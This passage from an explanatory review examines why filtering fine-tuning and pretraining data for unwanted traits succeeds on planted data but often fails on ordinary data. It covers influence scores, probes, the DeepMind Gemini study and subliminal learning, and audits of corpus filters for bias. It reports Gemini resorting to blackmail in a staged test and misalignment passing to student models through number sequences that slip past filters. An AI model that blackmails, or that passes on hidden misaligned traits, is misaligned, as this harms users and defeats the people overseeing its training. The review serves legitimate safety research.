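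A vector filter also averages over tokens, so the same dilution could affect it, although Yu and colleagues didn't test trait directions. Suppose a 200-token answer contains a 10-token dangerous instruction. Each token in the instruction has a projection of 6, and each of the other 190 tokens has a projection of 1. The average is (10 × 6 + 190 × 1) / 200 = 1.25. A harmless but theatrical answer that scores 2 on every token would rank higher. Averaging tends to rank examples with a certain tone throughout above those with a single harmful sentence.

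### When a surface match is a real influence

Superficially similar text may really affect the model, so a resemblance in wording doesn't prove that a method is wrong. Experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", for which one would expect sentences that mention both Paris and France to matter most. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each fact mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method rescales gradients in a way that gives a single name more weight in a short text.

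The fragments look like errors of the method, but sentences that mention only Paris may not be. They make "Paris" a more probable answer in general, which could help the model complete the sentence correctly without any knowledge of capitals. There is direct evidence of such indirect influence for grammar. In a parallel study described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues selected the most influential sentences that *lack* a given construction. Removing those sentences hurt the model's command of the construction more than removing the same number at random.

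The same could hold for traits. A villain's monologue or a sarcastic blog post might make a model slightly worse even though it recommends nothing harmful, and Vetter and colleagues' steering results make this plausible for some styles. Having a trait and teaching it are different properties of an example, and a projection measures neither directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its tool, which retrieves training text by its similarity to a model's internal state, as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

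Paulo and colleagues show that identifying harmful examples can differ greatly from identifying the ones that most influence training. On a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard separated the halves almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998. Influence scores had an AUROC of only 0.917, yet filtering by them changed misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. On career advice that was all bad, removing the least influential fifth raised misalignment from about 45% to almost 55%, while randomly removing the same amount barely changed it. The low-influence examples were still harmful, and training on them alone produced a misaligned model, but in the full dataset they took the place of more potent examples.

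The most influential examples also differed between models. Influence scores worked best on the model that produced them and transferred only partly to others. This favors scores computed from the model being trained, including projections, over a judge's rating, which doesn't depend on that model. But projections have this advantage only if they reflect what makes an example influential for that particular model, and none of these studies has tested whether they do on data that are harmful throughout.

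## Why does filtering work on planted data and fail on ordinary training data?

Most of the successful filters so far had the easy task of finding a known set of bad examples that researchers had mixed into harmless data. In ordinary training data, nobody knows in advance which examples cause an unwanted behaviour, or even whether a small set of examples causes it. Rosser and Lee found that the same scoring methods worked on planted data but mostly failed on ordinary data.

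### Recovering planted examples

Rosser and Lee's planted dataset, mentioned earlier, has 12,000 examples, half risky financial advice and half ordinary conversation. For each method, they dropped the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model on the rest. Their influence method was EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions that accounts for the curvature of the loss. Their probe was the logistic regression on activations described earlier. They also used an LLM judge, a Gemini Flash model that read each example without access to activations.

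Another method, activation shift, compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee took questions that bring out the behaviour and averaged how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activations on them. Scaled to length one, this average gives a direction $\hat{\mathbf v}$. An example scores highly if fine-tuning moved its own activation the same way:

$$s(x)=\hat{\mathbf v}^{\top}\,[\,\mathbf h_{\text{after}}(x)-\mathbf h_{\text{before}}(x)\,]$$

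None of these scores is a projection onto a persona vector, though the probe comes close.

| Method | Risky examples dropped | Harmless examples dropped | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

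The judge worked best by a wide margin, and the probe did well. Influence was not clearly better than random removal, because each rate comes from about 800 answers and has a sampling error of more than one percentage point. Activation shift removed fewer risky examples than influence but left half as much misalignment. Variation between training runs may explain some of that gap, but the gap also fits the earlier finding that some harmful examples matter much more than others.

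The probe's low rate is surprising, because it left 1,417 risky examples in the training data. Paulo and colleagues found that a model trained on a random 5% of a dataset of bad career advice, or about 300 examples, became slightly more misaligned than one trained on the whole dataset. The likely difference is that their dataset contained only bad advice, while Rosser and Lee's model also saw 4,583 harmless conversations, which taught it to answer normally. If that is right, a filter tested on planted data with plenty of harmless examples only has to remove enough risky examples for the harmless ones to outweigh the rest.

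The test was also easier than filtering ordinary data because half the examples were risky and the filter dropped exactly as many as the researchers had planted. The probe caught 76% of the risky examples and wrongly dropped 24% of the harmless ones. As in the earlier example of a rare trait, the same error rates would give much worse results on ordinary data. If only 1% of documents were risky, 97% of those the probe removed would be harmless.

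All the risky examples were about finance, while the harmless ones were general conversation. A filter that dropped everything about money would have caught nearly all the planted examples. We can't tell from this dataset whether the probe detected recklessness or just the topic of investment. A fairer test would include plenty of sensible financial advice. The judge's result is somewhat better evidence, since the judge was instructed to ignore the topic.

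### The same methods on ordinary data

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B before its supervised fine-tuning. The model had already been through mid-training, a stage of 100 billion tokens that concentrates on mathematics, code, instruction following and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data OLMo's developers used, and looked for behaviours that appeared afterwards. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing requests. They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour.

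They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores for a behaviour and retrained. For every behaviour except refusal, this was generally no better than removing the same number at random, and often worse. For both-sides framing, they also tried removing progressively more examples using the judge that had been perfect on the planted data, but this was never better than random removal. The behaviour became less common as the dataset shrank, whichever examples they dropped.

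Some of these behaviours don't seem to need examples. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, many of the same behaviours appeared, including presenting both sides of an issue, which a model is unlikely to learn from programming solutions. Their best guess is that almost any fine-tuning data of this kind moves the model into an assistant-like mode that includes these behaviours.

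They checked this guess by cutting off a fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and asking the earlier model to continue. For most behaviours the earlier model did much the same thing, so fine-tuning had brought the behaviour out rather than taught it. The two exceptions were refusal and validating feelings. This supports the guess for behaviours such as both-sides framing, but it doesn't explain why filtering barely affected validating feelings, which fine-tuning did teach. Perhaps thousands of mildly sympathetic answers each contribute a little, so dropping the most effusive ones would leave much of the effect in place.

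The results for refusal are consistent with specific examples being responsible. Removing high-scoring examples reduced refusal, and it came back when Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of examples, as ranked by the judge and the probe, to the coding-only data. Goodfire reduced a similar behaviour by filtering OLMo 2's preference data. Refusals answer a distinctive kind of request and look unlike other answers, so once a filter has removed the obvious cases, there may be little left in the data that teaches a model to refuse.

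The result for bold text is more doubtful. Rosser and Lee stripped the asterisks that mark bold text from training examples, and the retrained model used bold as much as before. A reader who attempted a quick replication with help from Anthropic's model Claude reported that removing bold helped when applied to the right data, and that Rosser and Lee had removed it only from coding data. The reader also couldn't reproduce the original baseline of 29%, from which fine-tuning had raised the use of bold to 96%. In the replication, the model already used bold 69% of the time before fine-tuning. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and may have used a different mix of questions. If 69% is right, fine-tuning added 27 percentage points instead of 67, so there was much less for any filter to undo.

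The experiment's small scale also matters. The model trained on 25,000 examples had only partly learned to behave like an assistant. On a test of whether a model behaves like an assistant at all, it scored above zero 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model and 14.5% for the model before fine-tuning. Filtering might work differently on the full dataset, which has a hundred times as many examples of each behaviour.

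### Dropping examples and replacing them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem with Gemini and tried to explain it in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). The team had good reason to expect fine-tuning data to matter. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind had compared released Gemini models with versions trained only through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, without later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both gave very similar results on a range of safety tests.

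The filtering study looked at three behaviours in Gemini. It expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. It sometimes doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents with that date. It sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team selected training data with LLM judges, not projections or probes, so the results concern data filtering in general.

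To trace the behaviours, the team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and varied which model wrote the answers. They then took Gemini 3 Flash straight after pretraining and fine-tuned it on each version. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, Flash showed date confusion and blackmail. When the answers came from OLMo's original data or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, both behaviours largely disappeared. The prompts were identical, so the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own prompts to OLMo's, and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

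The team next looked for the answers responsible. At least one of the competing answers mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 prompts, and at least one involved role-play in 540. Starting from a dataset of Gemini answers, the team could remove date confusion by replacing the answers to the date prompts with OLMo's, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

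A toy model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each training answer adds to or subtracts from a score, and the model is confused about dates if the total is positive. Answers to 700 date prompts count for 1 point each, and answers to 9,300 other prompts count for 0.05 each. Gemini's answers add points, and OLMo's subtract them.

| Answers to date prompts | Answers to other prompts | Total |
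|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 700 + 465 = 1,165 |
| Dropped | Gemini | 465 |
| OLMo | Gemini | −700 + 465 = −235 |
| Gemini | OLMo | 700 − 465 = 235 |

The date prompts have by far the most influence per example, and a filter that found them would have ranked the data correctly. Dropping them still leaves the model confused, because all the remaining votes are on the same side. Replacing the answers removes 700 votes from that side and adds 700 to the other. The last row matches the team's finding that Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to produce the trait when OLMo wrote all the others. Real training has no sharp threshold. When the team replaced answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share written by Gemini.

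The cause of blackmail was harder to identify. Training on nearly every subset of Gemini answers that the team tried increased it, including answers to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a model that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail in a staged scenario. If so, the model learns blackmail from a correlated feature, and a filter that measured malice perfectly would leave the cause of the blackmail in the data, since most role-play is harmless.

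The study began with seven hypotheses about why filters fail. Its experiments count against several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Hypothesis | Why dropping examples would fail | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild cases of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Answers transmit the trait without showing it | Evidence against, because the model that wrote the answers and the model trained on them began with different parameters |
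| Persona from pretraining | A few examples about being Gemini revive a character the model met in pretraining | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits respond differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still fit a character with the trait | Still possible, with mild support from the smooth effect of mixing |
| Underspecification | The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Evidence against for date confusion and blackmail; open for negative emotion |
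| Bad prompts | Some prompts produce the trait whoever answers them | Evidence against for date confusion and blackmail; open for negative emotion |
| Fixed by pretraining | The trait survives any fine-tuning data | Evidence against for date confusion and blackmail; pretraining may contribute to negative emotion |

The two hypotheses that hold up best, mild cases and a persona inferred from fine-tuning, are hard to tell apart. An answer written as if it were 2024 could be a mild case of date confusion or another sign of a Gemini-like character. The consequence for a developer is similar either way, because much of the evidence for the trait is in examples that a filter wouldn't flag.

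Luo, Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast with a different scoring method in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affect whether a model admits it can't answer a question. In four small models, they selected 2.5% of the data and either deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. Deletion and extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting changed the behaviour strongly in whichever direction they chose, and more than rewriting random examples did.

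In one example, a question asks whether two pieces of music are similar, and the original answer bluffs. Deleting that answer leaves many other bluffs in the dataset, while rewriting it adds an admission of ignorance to an example that the influence score suggests will affect how the model answers other questions. Any set of rewritten answers would teach some caution, but the comparison with random rewriting shows that the ranking contained useful information that deletion failed to use. A filter that does no better than random removal may therefore have found the right examples but deleted them when rewriting would have worked better.

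### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the most troubling of the seven hypotheses for anyone who filters data. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. The term comes from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

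In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only completions made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model with no special preference showed no comparable change.

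Misalignment spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, against less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. They discarded wrong answers and anything an LLM judge found suspicious, which removed 56% of the teacher's output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

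Cloud and colleagues also proved that something like this should happen whenever teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher takes a small step ε**d** in parameter space that strengthens a trait. For any text *x*, let the matrix **J** describe how the model's output responds to each parameter. The teacher's step changes its output on *x* by about ε**Jd**. A student that starts where the teacher did, and learns to close the squared gap between the two outputs, takes a first step proportional to **J**ᵀ(ε**Jd**). The overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is

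$$\big(\varepsilon\,\mathbf J^{\top}\mathbf J\,\mathbf d\big)\cdot \mathbf d \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert \mathbf J\mathbf d\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait, whatever the content of *x*. If the student starts from different parameters, its matrix differs from **J** and the gap between the outputs includes every other difference between the two models, so the guarantee no longer holds. The result also covers only a small first step, so we can infer little from it about how strong the trait becomes.

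Cloud and colleagues' experiments agreed with this condition, since traits passed between models with the same or closely matched starting points but not reliably between others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that traits can also pass between unrelated models, though less often and much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, Pythia-160M, which is very small, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo models was about as rare.

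When the conditions hold, filtering out all text that looks like the trait doesn't remove the trait. The implication for filters that use activations is less clear. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a single direction in the model's activations accounts for most of the effect. They computed it as the average shift the system prompt causes in the teacher's activations, much as one would compute a persona vector. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, its students learned almost none of the trait. Fine-tuning on numbers generated without this intervention moved the student's activations along a closely aligned direction. A trait with no trace in the text can therefore still correspond to a direction in the model.

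That does not necessarily favour projection filters. The direction appears in the teacher because of its system prompt and in the student because of its training, but a filter would have to find it in an untrained student that is only reading numbers. Blank and colleagues found that the gradients on such data have a small, consistent component along the direction. It is unclear whether projections have one too, and even if they do, a small component is hard to filter.

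Suppose sequences from the owl-loving teacher score 0.05 higher on average than ordinary ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. One of the teacher's sequences then outscores an ordinary one only 51.4% of the time. The average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 0.01, so the dataset as a whole would be easy to distinguish from clean data whose average is known. But if each sequence affects the student equally and the noise is irrelevant to training, dropping the top-scoring tenth removes a tenth of the effect, as dropping a random tenth would. Projections might therefore detect such a dataset and still be useless for choosing which examples to drop. Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which is consistent with a weak signal in each example.

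Tang and colleagues show that the signal can be spread thinly across a dataset. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's sequences, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these random sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. The signal in that case consists of slightly unusual number frequencies across thousands of sequences, so no single sequence contains it. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% of the transfer survived, so the order and context of the numbers matter more there.

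Gradient-based scores have had mixed success. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, planted animal preferences in three models through number sequences and tried to filter them out with three approximations to influence. Dropping whole examples worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B and less well for elephants in the same model. In OLMo-3-7B, it had no measurable effect except for dogs. Masking individual tokens was more reliable. Much of the signal seems to sit in scattered tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers, so averaging over a whole example dilutes it. They mention projection onto the learned direction as an alternative that needs less compute, but they did not test it.

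Rewriting examples may again work better than dropping them. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers within a response destroys the signal, though the frequency experiment with Pythia suggests that shuffling would not always destroy it.

Subliminal learning is still not the likely explanation for the failures on ordinary data. OLMo 3's fine-tuning answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which belong to other model families, so Rosser and Lee's student did not learn from a closely related model. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about its own experiment, in which a Flash model learned from a Pro model with different initial parameters. It adds that the students did not simply copy their teachers, since they showed less date confusion but more blackmail. The argument from initial parameters would be weaker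 if Flash had earlier been trained to imitate a larger Gemini model, because Cloud and colleagues suggest that such training could make two models similar enough for traits to pass between them. But mild cases and a general assistant character explain the same results without any hidden signal.

### Is narrow fine-tuning a fair test?

Planted tests may also overstate success because narrow fine-tuning changes a model in an unusually simple way. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran both versions on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the difference revealed what that data was about. For example, adding the difference to the activations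 of a model trained on risky financial advice made the model bring up high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

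Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about the same thing, the model can lower its loss by always shifting its activations towards that thing. To test this, they undid the shift in three models. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

A constant shift like this would make data attribution easier. If every bad example pushes the model the same way, one direction can capture most of their effect, and a dot product with that direction will pick them out. Activation shift, one of the scores Rosser and Lee used, measures almost exactly this. In broad fine-tuning data, examples push in many directions, and a behaviour such as presenting both sides may have no single direction. Filtering can still fail on planted data, as the vector filter did on the arithmetic mistakes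 in Kowal and colleagues' data.

This criticism applies only partly to Rosser and Lee's planted test, because half of their dataset was already unrelated conversation. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Adding even a tenth as much made a clear difference, and with equal amounts their agents could no longer identify the topic. But their mixing experiments used models trained on false facts rather than bad advice, and measured traces in a finished model rather than the success of a filter. So the study gives a reason to distrust narrow tests but doesn't show how much they overstate filtering's success.

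An informal experiment from 2026 also gives reason to doubt that the shift represents a harmful persona. It compared persona vectors for between 48 and 200 roles, such as the default assistant, from models before and after narrow fine-tuning. Most of the change was a single shift shared by all the roles. Steering against this shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models, but the same kind of shift also appeared in a narrowly fine-tuned model that had stayed aligned and coherent.

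Misalignment was more closely related to the assistant role's shift relative to the other roles than to the overall shift, although only the Qwen family had enough models for a meaningful statistical test. A score built from the overall shift could therefore rank examples by how strongly they pull the model towards a narrow subject. When that subject is also the harmful part of the data, as in most planted tests, the score will appear to detect harm.

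## Whose writing and which topics do corpus filters remove?

Developers filtered web text long before anyone scored it with trait projections, and researchers have examined the older filters in much more detail. Most of these filters use only a document's text, without any model activations. Like projection filters, they can respond to topic, genre and dialect as well as to the harm or quality they are meant to measure. Audits show how large these effects are in ordinary web text, where nobody planted the harmful examples.

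### How corpus filters choose text

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a widely used pretraining dataset, comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4's creators dropped every document that contained any word from a public list of obscenities, slurs and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

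A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. The Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, learned from online comments that annotators had marked for insults, threats, profanity or attacks on identity groups. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a reader would find it toxic. The developer chooses the score above which the filter removes a text.

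A quality classifier needs no labels of this kind, because it learns to tell a trusted collection from random web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, the trusted collection consisted of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. A document's score is

$$P(\text{trusted}\mid x)=\sigma\big(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf f(x)+b\big)$$

where **f**(x) records the words and short word sequences in document *x*, training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is the same logistic regression that Rosser and Lee used for their probe, with words in place of activations. It also has the same weakness as a trait direction. The weights pick up anything that differs between the two collections, and Wikipedia differs from a random web page in its subjects as well as its care.

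Some newer filters ask a language model to rate each document, or train a small classifier to imitate such ratings.

### One forbidden word

C4's word list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. Any filter that removes a document for a single listed word is more likely to remove long documents. If, for example, one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words occur independently, the filter removes a document of *n* words with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 4% for 430 words, 13% for 1,400 and over 99.9% for an 80,000-word novel.

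Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Although the list mostly targets sexual language, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The remaining 69% can't all have been harmless, since the list also contains slurs and a cluster's subject is a poor guide to its tone.

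Dodge and colleagues also measured how much more often 22 kinds of identity mention occurred in removed documents than chance would predict. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal, ahead of race and ethnicity. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

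The differences between dialects were larger. A classifier trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data assigned each document to the English dialect it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

African American English has its own grammatical rules, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". It has no special connection with obscenity, but the list includes a reclaimed slur that many of its speakers use inoffensively among themselves.

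These labels are less reliable than they appear in the table. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect classifier and had three native speakers of African American English read some of the documents it picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore covers a mixture of African American English, pages about hip hop and search-engine spam. The word list had not removed three quarters of the documents in the readers' sample, so the mixture may be different among those it did remove.

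The counts in the newer study give a similar removal rate. The word list reduced the number of documents labelled as African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. The 166,000 removed documents make up only about half a percent of everything the list removed. Someone who read a thousand removed documents would find five or six of them, and would have no reason to suspect that the list had deleted more than a third of the group.

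The documents that passed the filters were a poor sample of the dialect. The readers thought that 51% of the documents in the filtered corpus with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't look like human writing, and some came from corporate social media accounts trying to sound fashionable. Songs and posts that disguised a forbidden word with asterisks or a variant spelling also passed the filters. The readers judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes, though they agreed with one another on this no more than expected by chance.

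### What quality classifiers prefer

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The articles are similar in genre, and the researchers could link each school to data about its surroundings. They used one regression to compare opinion pieces and another to compare schools' average scores.

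| Difference, with the other measured factors held fixed | Change in quality score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Opinion piece about Trump and the election instead of food | +35 |
| Opinion piece about sport instead of food | +25 |
| Article twice as long | +9 |
| Article uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |
| School in a fully urban county instead of a fully rural one | +7 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +1 |
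| Share of local adults with degrees 17 points higher | +1 |

The paper emphasises that the classifier favours schools in richer, more educated and more urban places. But wealth has a small effect compared with topic. An eightfold increase in home values adds about 3 points to the average score, while switching from restaurants to the presidential election adds 35. The measured characteristics of schools and places explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

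Gururangan and colleagues then compared the classifier's scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored similarly. Among essays from an English test for foreign students, answers to a question about advertising scored far higher than answers to any other question, and the examiner's grade made no significant difference once the question was held fixed. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction. These results make sense if the classifier favours text that resembles its reference collection in subject and prose, since advertising is a common subject in news and encyclopedias and verse is rare in both.

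In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a broader range of web writing than school newspapers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify the owner's interests, occupation and location, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. To compare the filters, they assumed each would remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter whose scores were unrelated to group would then remove about 10% of each group's pages.

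The GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. A classifier with only Wikipedia as its reference removed 20% of pages by women who call themselves "momma". If the developer instead kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, the GPT-3-style classifier would keep 38% of those by news correspondents. These differences reflect the reference collections, since Wikipedia and Reddit link to many news reports and few property listings. Filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

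Contrary to the researchers' predictions, nearly all the filters preferred pages by individuals to the polished text of organisations, even within the same topic, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. Filters based on the same reference text can also remove different topics, much as two "evil" vectors can rank documents differently. One filter scored text by how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia could predict it, and its ranking of topics had a correlation of only 0.38 with that of the Wikipedia-based classifier.

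Filters that identify English text had a geographical bias. One common tool was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages did mix languages, but the tools also misclassified foreign names and products as non-English text.

### Harm filters in 2025

Filters that target harmful text have a different bias from quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web text from August 2024 and counted the named people the filters removed. They grouped people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", which covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

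| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
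| Quality classifier (Reddit links) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Word lists and most toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, although the classifiers removed less than 1% of any group's mentions. With the Perspective API, the difference was negligible. "Pornographic actor" was the most frequent occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it wasn't among the most frequent in the unfiltered text. The difference therefore seems to arise partly because the filters remove text about pornography, a topic in which women are over-represented. The study counts people whom a text *mentions*, so it doesn't show whether the filters remove writing *by* women.

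The harm filters often flagged different sentences. The profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the toxicity classifier used for Dolma. A developer who chooses one of these filters is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, probably without meaning to.

Both quality classifiers increased the proportion of sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the flagged ones. The one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged proportion by about a quarter (69/55 ≈ 1.25).

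Dialect bias also appears in filters that use language-model ratings instead of word counts. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web documents that the dialect classifier had confidently labelled as African American or white-aligned English. Thirteen filters gave lower scores to the African American group. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as a reference, so at most one of the filters based on language-model ratings did not share the bias.

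FineWeb-Edu was selected from the FineWeb corpus by a strict filter of this kind, a classifier trained to imitate Llama 3 70B's ratings of web pages for educational value. Documents labelled as African American English make up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. This thirtyfold drop doesn't measure the filter's response to dialect alone, because a filter for educational text would discard most casual conversation in any dialect.

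The comparison of the 16 filters has a similar problem, because the two groups of documents differed in length and presumably in subject, and confident dialect labels were often wrong in C4. In a second experiment, which used texts from known sources, most filters favored transcripts of African American speech over tweets, and tweets over hip hop lyrics. Genre therefore affects filtering within the dialect, and it probably explains some of the difference between dialects too. A cleaner test would hold the meaning constant and change only the dialect.

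### What the model loses

To test how filtering affects the trained model, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered corpora, then fine-tuned and tested them all in the same way. Models that had seen less toxic text, as judged by the Perspective API, wrote less of it, but they also generalised less well to question answering and were worse at identifying toxic language. This last weakness is a problem for content moderation, which depends on models that recognise abuse.

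Quality filtering had the opposite effects. It improved performance on most tasks, even though it left less training data, and made the models more likely to write toxic text. That agrees with what Stranisci and Hardmeier later found about flagged sentences. In the corpora that Longpre and colleagues studied, highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones. Books were the most readable and most toxic source.

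*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, examined who is worse off when training data is filtered. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that the Perspective API scored above a threshold. Each model then generated 25 continuations for each of 100,000 short prompts. The last two columns give the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counted as toxic.

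| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Ordinary prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

For ordinary prompts, removing the most toxic 15% of documents brought more than half of the total improvement. Removing the next 63% brought the rest but made the model much worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, the model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its loss (the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token) rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic.

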